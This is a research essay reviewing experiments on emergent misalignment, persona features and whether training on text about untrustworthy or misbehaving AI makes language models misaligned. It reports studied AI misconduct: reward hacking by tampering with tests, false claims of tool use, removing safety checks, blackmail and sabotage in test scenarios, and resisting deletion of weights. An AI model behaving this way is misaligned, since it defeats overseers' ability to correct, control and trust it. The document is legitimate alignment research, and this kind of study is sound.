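Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. Training gave the model no examples of bad answers, only a higher score when its own answers were bad. Such scores carry much less information than 6,000 written examples, so Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had some representation of misalignment. Its private reasoning sometimes described it as playing a "bad boy" character.

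#### The ten features

To find that representation in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues ranked the SAE features by how much their activation rose on the 44 questions, averaged over nine misaligned copies. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then tuned the steering strength for each of the 40 so that at most a tenth of the answers were incoherent. These are the ten features with the strongest effect, in the order the researchers list them.

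| Rank by rise | Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Fan fiction and comic banter |
| 340 | "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense, said sarcastically |
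| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about popular franchises |
| 401 | Fiction and narration | Stories of mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down what happens |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

A rise in activation was not enough to put a feature on the list, since nine features that rose more than the toxic persona did were left off. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a replication on open models, likewise found that most of the features that shifted furthest did not appear to concern alignment.

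None of these features is about AI. GPT-4o must have read a great deal about hostile machines, yet the characters that appeared when it misbehaved were human bigots, villains and satirists. The feature labels are approximate, because people and a language model assigned them by reading the passages that activate each feature most. But if the labels are roughly right, articles about untrustworthy AI could work through these features only by strengthening a character who is not an AI.

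The toxic persona had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people. OpenAI's summary gives the example of two German airmen in the Second World War laughing about shooting at civilians. In conversations with users, it is most active on attempts to make the model play a character without rules, and its activity distinguishes these attempts from ordinary requests very well.

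When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature, it began to talk like a comic-book villain and, when offered a single wish, asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the misaligned copies away from the feature reduced misalignment. It almost disappeared in the copy trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so the feature probably does not account for all of the misalignment. The other features had their own effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while the sarcasm and satire feature made it give more false answers.

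#### A rise before any misbehaviour

The toxic persona feature can become more active in a model that still passes the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Even mild misalignment required 25 percent bad health advice or 75 percent insecure code. But with only 5 percent incorrect answers, the feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still zero.

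They also trained a copy of GPT-4o to reward hack, by tampering with the tests for its code or writing the expected results into the code. It scored 0 percent on the 44 questions, but again the toxic persona was more active than in a copy trained to write honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. In further tests, the reward hacker was more willing to claim it had used tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that got in its way.

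This matters for suspicion text because its effects, if any, may well be small. Suppose training on distrustful articles makes the toxic persona more active, but the model still answers all 44 questions well. That might be an early stage of misalignment, a sign of misconduct that the questions miss, or a harmless side effect of training on gloomy prose. The two cases from Wang and colleagues suggest how to tell these apart. A researcher could train the model on more of the same text to see whether bad answers eventually appear, and test for particular kinds of dishonesty as well as general malice.

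#### Reversing the change

The misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, its misalignment score was close to zero. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving a score of about 0.5 percent after 35 steps. But after the health advice the toxic persona was still more active than in the original model, so some of the internal change remained when the misaligned behaviour was almost gone.

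This repair was easy, and developers train assistants on far more than 120 good answers after pretraining, so there is reason to doubt that a shift caused by pretraining text would survive into a finished assistant. This evidence is not conclusive, because the insecure code was a small amount of data added late in training, and pretraining text might have a more lasting effect.

### Why a malicious persona lowers the loss

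Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a malicious persona the model learned in pretraining, because doing so makes those answers more probable and so reduces the loss. The persona comes with a range of other behaviour, which is why the model also goes wrong on subjects that were never in the fine-tuning data.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a model predicting an assistant's reply gives 1 percent weight to a malicious character and 99 percent to a helpful one. The malicious character would give a particular piece of dangerous medical advice 20 percent of the time, and the helpful one 0.1 percent. The model then assigns the advice a probability of about 0.3 percent, for a loss of 5.8. If the malicious character's weight rose to 50 percent, the probability would be about 10 percent and the loss 2.3. This change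 would teach the model nothing new about medicine, and it would also make the model's answers about money and politics worse.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this directly. They steered the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, without any fine-tuning, and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. So from the start, training on incorrect advice could lower the loss by strengthening the persona.

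Drake and Eberstadt measured the same pressure in Qwen2.5-32B as a slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as the activations move along the persona direction:

$$L(h + \alpha \hat v) \approx L(h) + \alpha\, \hat v \cdot \nabla_h L$$

A negative slope means that moving toward the persona helps. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, so only the gap between the two can reflect the harm in the insecure answers. Drake and Eberstadt got a clearer result from four models that had each finished full fine-tuning on a different dataset. The models had the same order when ranked by the size of the slope as when ranked by their rate of misaligned answers, which rose from 0.1 percent for insecure code, through extreme sports and risky financial advice, to 21.7 percent for bad medical advice. Four models is a small sample, and Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative.

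Experiments that intervene during training give further support, though some of the results are counterintuitive. The persona vectors recipe adds the malicious direction while the model trains on bad data, to limit the trait. Training then shifts the model less in that direction, and it ends up with less of the trait. Drake and Eberstadt instead pushed models away from the persona while training them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 19 to 28 percent at 32 billion parameters, and from 24 to 50 percent at 7 billion. They suggest that the optimizer overcompensated for the push.

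But strengthening a persona is only one way to reduce the loss. After LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time. After full fine-tuning on the same data, the rate was 0.3 percent, even though the model still learned to write insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the model can learn the narrow skill without the persona, while LoRA is more restricted and uses the persona because the model already has it. When the training data was bad medical advice, both methods produced broad misalignment.

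### How far the persona explanation goes

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that models fine-tuned on harmful data have acquired an evil persona. For 822 prompts from real users, they measured how closely each prompt's activation in the model before harmful fine-tuning resembled those of the harmful training data. The closer the resemblance, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told an ordinary model to play an evil character, its answers were evil regardless of the subject and showed no such pattern.

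They also question whether there is a single misalignment direction. In the Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine of 0.77. But the medical-advice direction was almost orthogonal to the one from insecure code, with a cosine of −0.04, and ablating the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it *more* misaligned. Rewriting advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same.

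This is good evidence against a complete switch of character but weaker evidence against a partial one, since a persona could easily come out more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. Nadaf's experiments are hard to explain without some common structure, because the deleted directions came from a model that had not yet seen any harmful data. Drake and Eberstadt take a middle position, describing a group of related directions that overlap a little. After correcting for the tendency of all activations to vary more in some directions than others, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs of datasets they compared.

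An experiment on suspicion text should therefore measure several misaligned-persona directions, since a model that has not moved along one could have moved along another. Li and colleagues' results also suggest testing the model with questions about AI and its trustworthiness. If the effect depends on how similar a prompt is to the training text, any effect of newspaper columns about AI should be largest on these questions, which resemble the columns more than a request for a recipe does.

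### What the training text has to contain

This mechanism works only if the loss is computed on some words that a malicious character would be more likely to produce than a helpful assistant would. Bad advice in the assistant's replies meets that condition, unlike correct advice.

Training on wrong answers does not always make the toxic persona much more active. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on flawed answers that people had written, including bad solutions to mathematics problems and vulnerable code from public projects, and the persona hardly became more active. Some of these models did give misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent, and training on good human answers had a similar effect. One possible reason the persona changed so little is that the errors were honest, so a malicious author would not explain them better than a mistaken one. Wang and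 colleagues do not claim this, and they do not rule out that other human data could cause emergent misalignment.

The context must not supply an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour either. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the explanation was that the code was for a security course. Inoculation prompting supplies one deliberately, by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompt. This protection may be weaker in smaller models. Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on both the educational and non-educational versions of the code. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers with the non-educational version, but after training, the educational version had produced at least as many misaligned answers.

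Finally, the harmful words have to come from a speaker whose traits carry over to the assistant. This happens automatically when the speaker is the assistant, but is much less certain when the speaker is a character in a document.

Most suspicion text does not meet these conditions. Strengthening a malicious persona would not help a model predict a wary columnist, or the story of Ruth and her year of correct entries. A deceitful persona does help it predict a story in which an accused AI lies to its accusers, but that story is also misconduct text. Even a disapproving article can contain such material if it quotes the people it criticizes. For example, one of the passages that most activated the toxic persona came from a news report about an award for the year's worst sexist remarks.

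Articles that only express distrust would probably have to work less directly, through their descriptions of AI systems.

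## The argument from suspicion to a misaligned persona, premise by premise

The argument that distrustful articles can make a model malicious through what they imply about AI systems has four premises:

1. Text that treats AI with suspicion implies that AI systems have a bad character.
2. A model applies what it reads about AI systems to itself.
3. Learning this strengthens a misaligned persona, and does not merely add to the model's knowledge of people's opinions.
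4. The change survives later training.

Each of the four premises could be only partly true, and the effect would then shrink at every step. If each step halved it, about 6 percent would be left.

TurnTrout (2025), the pen name of DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, already warned developers about text of this kind in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The main example is a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals. TurnTrout suggests that a powerful model that learns to predict this post becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Such a forecast can be suspicion text without being misconduct text. In the comments, TurnTrout explained that the concern is that text saying "AI deceives" strengthens the model's own tendency to deceive, not that it teaches the model about deception. A model may well learn about deception whatever developers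 leave out of its training data.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives a reason why text that treats AI as untrustworthy might push models toward misaligned personas. They predict that training a model to give reply *y* to input *x* makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*. On this view, training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. For example, insecure code that nobody asked for is evidence against the Assistant being competent and ethical. Marks and colleagues argue that plain statements about the Assistant can be evidence too, since a model can learn facts about the Assistant the same way it learns other facts.

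Research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on information from its training that the prompt does not contain, supports these premises. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They asked the model to reply as Pangolin, using a prompt that did not mention German. Training GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description had almost no effect. After training on 300 different paraphrases of each, it performed the right task 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a model not trained on the descriptions. Accuracy rose with model size, so current models would probably do better. Distrust of AI appears in training text in much the same form as the paraphrases, with many people expressing the same idea in different words.

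### Whether distrust implies a bad character

Distrust is also evidence about the person who feels it. A columnist may be wary of every new technology, and a ship's crew may accuse the computer of a murder that the doctor committed. How much a reader should learn about AI from a distrustful column depends on how much likelier the column would be if AI really were malicious:

$$\frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(\bar B \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(T \mid \bar B)} \cdot \frac{P(B)}{P(\bar B)}$$

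Here B is the hypothesis that AI systems are malicious, B̄ is the hypothesis that they are not, and T is the column. Suppose a reader initially gives B a probability of 5 percent. If people would be four times as likely to write such columns in a world with malicious AI as in a world without it, reading one should raise the probability to 17 percent. If they would be only 1.2 times as likely, it should raise the probability to 6 percent.

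Weak evidence can add up, though. Ten columns, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the reader's probability from 5 percent to 25 percent if they were independent. Columnists read one another, so the true figure would be lower. Models can combine hints in roughly this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning (2025)* describes earlier work by Treutlein and colleagues, in which models inferred what something was from training examples that each identified it only partially.

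A careful reader would also discount unreliable sources, and models can learn to do this. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also showed which outlet was right. When TechNews was right 75 percent of the time, the model repeated TechNews's description for 92 percent of the remaining chatbots. This experiment tested only whether the model repeated the more reliable outlet's description. Early attempts to test whether it also acted on that description were inconclusive.

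Models are much worse at discounting a claim on the grounds that the document itself calls it false. Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 10,000 documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with strongly worded notices before and after the text saying that none of it had happened. The models still came to believe that he had won. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes these results and reproduces the effect in Qwen3-8B, which identified such claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. Models have no trouble with the same kind of notice when it appears in a prompt, so the failure comes from training. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model trained on examples of misbehaviour marked as forbidden adopted the misbehaviour at nearly the same rate as a model trained on those examples without the label.

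Slocum and colleagues had already found that disclaimers did little to weaken belief in plausible falsehoods but did weaken belief in egregious ones. The claim that a pop star won Olympic gold is implausible, so the two results don't fit together perfectly. The wording of the denial may matter. In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that a flat statement that the document was false had little effect, but models believed the claims significantly less when the text named a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert's denial.

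These findings weaken the objection from unfair accusations. If a model reads that a crew wrongly accused the ship's computer of murder, but doesn't learn that the accusation was false, then it has learned about a murderous computer. But the story would then act as misconduct text even though the computer did nothing, so any harm it caused would not show that distrust alone is harmful. Ruth's private doubts about her bookkeeping AI are a better test of distrust alone because nobody in the story claims that the AI did anything wrong.

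Distrust might also do harm without implying that AI is bad. Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant believes humans have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and a resentful assistant might sabotage its developer. Their example of mistreatment is menial labour without consent. Years of suspicion could plausibly count as well, but only if the AI in the text had done nothing to deserve it. Nobody has shown that training on such text produces resentment, but because it might, refuting the first premise would not be enough to show that the text is harmless.

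### Whether the model applies it to itself

Berglund and colleagues told their model to be Pangolin, but a column about "AI" includes no instruction to be the AI it describes, so the model has to connect the description to itself.

A model can adopt behavior described in its training text when the text uses the model's name. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron added type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when it was being evaluated. The model then began adding them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

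Self-descriptions can also change a model's conduct even when they don't mention conduct. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues in which the assistant explained what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was its current running process, and others that it was its model family, its goal or its preferences. The researchers removed any dialogue that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. After training, the models that identified with their weights refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Across all versions and tests, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the predicted direction. But the assistant was speaking about itself in these dialogues, so the description clearly applied to it. Hao and Ho did not test articles by other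 people about AI in general.

A model might have one picture of AI systems in general and another of its own named character. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and significantly more when it had a different, randomly chosen name. They conclude that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character, and that without the name the model fell back on what its pretraining text had taught it to expect from an AI.

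This result supports the objection, since text about AI in general seems to have less influence on a model playing its own character. But that protection is limited, because the model still misbehaved under its own name, and the picture of AI it fell back on was worse. An unfamiliar name might lead to worse behaviour simply because safety training had never used it, so the experiment doesn't prove that stories about AI caused it.

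Even text about Claude does not fully transfer to what a model says about its own views. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's values, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives a reason to expect more overlap between the two pictures. The researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, covering conduct such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their answers correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28. So a model's account of itself is mostly an account of AI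 assistants, and text that changed the general account would probably change the personal one. Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Since these accounts predict conduct so poorly, a model could learn to describe itself as untrustworthy and still behave as before.

Models also apply text to themselves that isn't about AI. TurnTrout's essay cites an analysis that estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to stay switched on. The top result was a script featuring HAL 9000. As Bronson Schoen pointed out in the comments, the second was a scene about an exhausted man facing a snake, which would remain in the training data even if every story about hostile robots were removed.

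### Whether the result is a persona or only knowledge

To imitate a columnist who distrusts AI, a model needs a persona for the columnist, which is separate from the assistant persona that answers users. The model could therefore learn from the columns without applying any of what it learns to the assistant persona.

Models do not keep their characters entirely separate, however. Marks and colleagues cite work on features that are active when a model reads about people with traits such as secrecy or sycophancy. Strengthening these features while the assistant was speaking made the assistant secretive or sycophantic. Marks and colleagues also found that the assistant's preferences can affect words that are not its own. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin and ask for help with an easy dice problem if it landed heads, or with poisoning a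 city's water supply if it landed tails. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model showed no clear preference.

In the coin experiment, the assistant influences another speaker, but the argument requires another speaker to influence the assistant. Even if that happens, a wary columnist's traits are not malicious. An assistant that picked them up would be anxious about AI and inclined to double-check things, which a developer might welcome.

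The argument therefore depends on the character that the columns describe. A model that learns "AI systems deceive people" might strengthen a deceitful persona and speak as it, or it might treat the sentence as a fact and act on it when it applies. Hao and Ho's results look more like the second. Their models did not become generally rebellious, and in tests of changes to things the model did not identify with, 14 of 20 average refusal rates fell. The models that identified with their weights also became more willing to accept being shut down when an identical copy would keep running, with approval rising from 47 percent before training to 74 percent after. That exception follows from the definition they had learned, and a rebellious persona would have little reason to make it. Their training text was neutral, though, and unlike "you are your weight file", a description of AI as deceitful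 gives a model a ready-made deceitful character.

Marks and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model may model both the Assistant and the kind of story the Assistant is in. In some stories, a helpful character later becomes corrupted, and suspicion often prepares readers for that change. A model trained on many of these stories might behave well until a user accused it of something, and then act like the corrupted character. That would be dangerous, but it would not necessarily shift the assistant's activations toward a malicious persona on ordinary questions, and a test that used only ordinary questions would miss it.

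### Whether the change survives later training

After training a model on the columns, developers train it on many examples of a helpful assistant. If training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is, these are far stronger evidence than a stranger's opinion of AI. A small number of such examples was enough to realign the model trained on insecure code.

The reply is that good examples teach good conduct mainly in situations like the ones they cover. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail and sabotage by Claude 4 models in this way. Most of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, without tools such as email that the model could operate itself. In scenarios with tools, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Post-training can therefore hide an expectation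 without removing it. Tice and colleagues also found that post-training weakened the effects of text about AI but did not eliminate them, although the text they studied described AI conduct rather than suspicion of AI.

Later training can also amplify behavior that a model has only read about. Berglund and colleagues showed this with two copies of a small Llama model, one of which had been trained on text saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both copies for cheerful film reviews, with a reward up to ten times larger for replying in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 steps, the copy that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88 percent of the time, while the other copy never learned to do this. By the end, the first copy tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

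If a developer's reward system accidentally rewards deception, a model that has read that AIs deceive might discover this sooner. But the German experiment depended on a large reward for exactly the behaviour described in the documents. Where the rewards favour honesty, the same process should counteract the columns' influence.

### Changing the training data or the discussion

Even if all four premises are true, it may not follow that people should stop writing distrustful things about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both *Taken out of context* and *AI 2027*, objected to that conclusion under TurnTrout's post. He accepted the post's claims and agreed that developers should experiment with removing gloomy text from training data. But he wrote that "the point to intervene is in the AIs, not in the human discourse." He said people need to be able to discuss openly how AI could be misaligned,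 and nobody should assume that AI will be safe if we only believe hard enough that it will.

TurnTrout at first resisted adding a disclaimer and called the question empirical, saying that public discussion does do harm if the effect is strong and most developers ignore it. TurnTrout then added a notice saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make no real difference among trillions of other tokens. Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that writing about misaligned AI was a mistake only if the rest of human text is safe to train on. If the rest is dangerous too, Randall argued, developers need the warnings.

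Kokotajlo's position seems right, because a few companies choose what goes into training data and can change it much more easily than millions of people can change what they write. The drawback of filtering, as the commenter Raemon noted, is that developers who want AI to help align more powerful AI need it to understand how alignment fails.

Penman's method might avoid that drawback by keeping the text and changing what the model learns from it. A small extra network edits the weight updates during training so that the model treats the documents as fiction. With this network, Qwen3-8B identified the false claims as fictional about 91 percent of the time, even though the documents no longer carried a warning. Penman also trained a version that made the model treat documents as part of a safety evaluation. A version that made the model treat documents as somebody's opinion of AI would be closer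 to what is needed for suspicion text, but Penman did not test one.

### What each premise predicts

If distrust implies a bad character, training on suspicion text should make a model predict worse conduct from AI systems, as well as more distrust from people. When the model continues a story about an AI that nobody has accused of anything, the AI should turn out to be a liar more often than before training. If resentment causes the misaligned persona instead, the most harmful text should be about honest AIs that people treat unfairly.

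If the model also applies the text to itself, articles about AI assistants should change its behaviour more than the same articles rewritten about bankers. Articles that use the model's own name should have the most effect when it is playing its own character, while articles about AI in general should have more effect when the prompt gives it an unfamiliar name.

A model with a misaligned persona should shift along misaligned-persona directions and give worse answers even on subjects unrelated to AI, as the mechanism claim requires. A model that had only learned what people think of AI would describe their opinions more accurately and otherwise behave as before. A model that had learned a story plot might pass every ordinary test and misbehave only after an accusation.

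If the effect of the suspicion text persists, two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it should still differ after identical post-training. The difference should be largest in situations that post-training rarely covered, such as long tasks with unfamiliar tools. If post-training overwrites the effect, the difference should shrink as the number of good examples grows, and it should not return when the model is given a new name or put in a strange setting.

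## What training on accounts of misbehaving AI does to behaviour

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on suspicion text alone, but several groups have trained models on misconduct text and measured how the models then behaved. Misconduct text should have the larger effect because it gives the model bad conduct to copy. If misconduct text barely changed behaviour, there would be little reason to worry about suspicion text.

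### Telling a model that it cheats

Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind in January 2025. Hu and colleagues wrote two lists of invented facts, one in which Claude never reward hacks and one in which it does so whenever it gets the chance. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expand each list into a large collection of documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, then trained several base models on one collection or the other. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review from a list of specifications.

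Training on the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking in a model called XL from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and training on the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 percent. In the base model of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after training on the cheating documents and fell to 2.9 percent after training on the honest ones. Haiku also tried more often to overwrite the tests that graded its code, though this stayed very rare, at 0.09 percent of cases compared with 0.02. One model did not cheat more after training on the cheating documents, and the researchers don't know why.

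Realistic assistant training removed most of the harm. Deception and test tampering returned to roughly their original rates. The remaining increases in milder reward hacking were small, and some may be noise.

These documents count as misconduct text because they report that Claude cheats. They describe a tendency rather than a particular incident, which makes them closer than most misconduct text to a columnist's general claim about AI. A model can evidently pick up some bad behaviour from description alone. But these documents name Claude and say what it does, so they are much more specific than a claim like "AI cannot be trusted", which names no model or act.

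### Pretraining on different text about AI

Hu and colleagues put all their documents at the end of pretraining, and warn that this made the invented facts artificially prominent. Tice and colleagues came closer to the way models normally encounter text about AI. Their main experiment compares four models that received different text about AI during 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text after the blocklist had removed AI-related documents. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

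The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and each of these had roughly 2,800 matching documents of each kind. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and these held-out questions had no matching documents.

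Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns show results for the finished assistants when a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, matched questions | Assistant, held-out questions |
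|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misconduct added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misconduct added in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misconduct added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Good conduct added in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Good conduct added at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

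The baseline of 45 percent is hard to interpret. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, as would one that always answered "A", because every question appears with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the other models did, and Tice and colleagues took its pretrained version from an earlier project. The rise from 45 to 51 percent could therefore come from something other than a new preference for misconduct.

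The good-conduct result is much clearer. A model that chooses the misaligned option only 9 percent of the time must be telling the two options apart and consistently preferring the aligned one. The improvement was almost as large on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios.

The filtered model also did better than the baseline, but the most frequently matched blocklist terms included "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks", so the improvement can't be credited to removing text that treats AI with suspicion. On personality questionnaires, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. A model that has learned little about AI might answer the two-option questions as an ordinary decent person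 would.

### Why the timing of the documents mattered

Misconduct documents had no effect on the held-out questions when they were spread through all of training, but they did when they were added late. Adding about 500 million tokens of them only in midtraining raised the held-out rate from 40 to 60 percent, and adding a similar amount at the very end raised it to 68 percent. The models given the documents late started from the same pretrained version as the baseline, which makes the comparison cleaner.

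The effect of misconduct text therefore failed to generalize only when the documents were mixed thinly into training from the start. However, the held-out questions were fairly similar to the matched ones. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and they covered many of the same risks, such as deception and power-seeking.

Post-training then reversed the order of two of the models. The assistant with misconduct documents throughout its training chose the misaligned option 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the assistant trained on ordinary web text. It also did better under the three other prompts the researchers tried and on the held-out questions.

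Tice and colleagues draw their explanation from earlier research on toxic text. If a model is trained on many examples of some bad behaviour early on, it may represent that behaviour more distinctly, which makes the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. This could be right, but some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. The models that received misconduct documents late were still worse than the baseline after the same post-training, at 42 and 43 percent. Perhaps they didn't train on the documents for long enough to form a distinct representation. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, so they gave the assistant little direct practice at being honest with its developer.

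Some of the improvement came before post-training. In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model that had received misconduct documents from the start became substantially less misaligned, although it was still receiving them at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They could afford only one training run per condition, and their error bars cover variation between question wordings, not between runs, so the reversal might not happen again.

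The models that received documents throughout pretraining are the better guide to the effect of the open web, because web pages about AI are also scattered through pretraining. In these models, misconduct text left the finished assistant no worse than the baseline. The researchers also found no hidden effect that came back later. When they trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the rates generally stayed where post-training had left them.

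In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents for a 3-billion-parameter model. The finished assistant chose better actions in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI when the reflections appeared from the start of pretraining, but not when they appeared only at the end. These reflections may work differently from the documents from Tice and colleagues, because they were written in the voice that would become the assistant's, while those documents describe AIs from the outside.

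### A larger model and more realistic tests

A two-option question shows what a model expects an AI to do, but a deployed model has to write answers and carry out tasks. OpenAI therefore tried the late version of the experiment on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good-conduct documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misconduct documents, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

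On the original two-option questions, the models ranked as expected, with the good-conduct model best and the misconduct model worst. Compared with the original study, however, the differences were smaller and all three models chose the aligned option much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The models did not keep this order in chat. OpenAI ran seven sets of tests, including real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to bring out deception, a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, and cases where it could remove safety checks to improve efficiency. The misconduct and good-conduct models scored similarly on five of the seven. The good-conduct model did better on the blackmail test, and the misconduct model on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every set as the model that had received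 no documents.

OpenAI also tested the models as agents. Some tests gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others gave them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The good-conduct model did best on tests of collusion between agents and falsified logs, which are close to the subjects of its documents. It did worst on a test of checking long documents.

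#### The salience hypothesis

The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts that stories about bad AIs make a model worse and stories about good AIs make it better, not that both make it better. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient, so the model more readily interprets situations in those terms. A model trained on thousands of discussions of AIs tempted to deceive someone might recognize a similar situation, and might then need fewer examples to learn good conduct during reinforcement learning.

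If this is right, the improvement in chat came from something the two sets of documents have in common, such as their subject matter. It did not come from the model adopting the character in the documents, because the two sets describe opposite characters. In a related point, Tice and colleagues note that their own good-conduct documents often show an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it. They think this may be why adding such documents worked better than filtering out discussion of AI.

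Salience cannot explain everything, though. On the two-option questions, good-conduct documents produced a rate of 1 percent at the very end of training, while misconduct documents produced a rate of 74 percent. Most likely, the AI's conduct in the documents matters on questions that resemble them, and its influence fades as the tests become less similar.

Salience may not always help either. In the reward-hacking experiment by Hu and colleagues, the XL model reasoned about maximizing its reward in 0.5 percent of responses before training. Training on documents about a cheating Claude raised this to 7.3 percent, and training on documents about an honest Claude raised it to 2.2 percent. Some of the honest Claude documents explained that honesty was the best way to earn reward, and so introduced the idea of pursuing reward.

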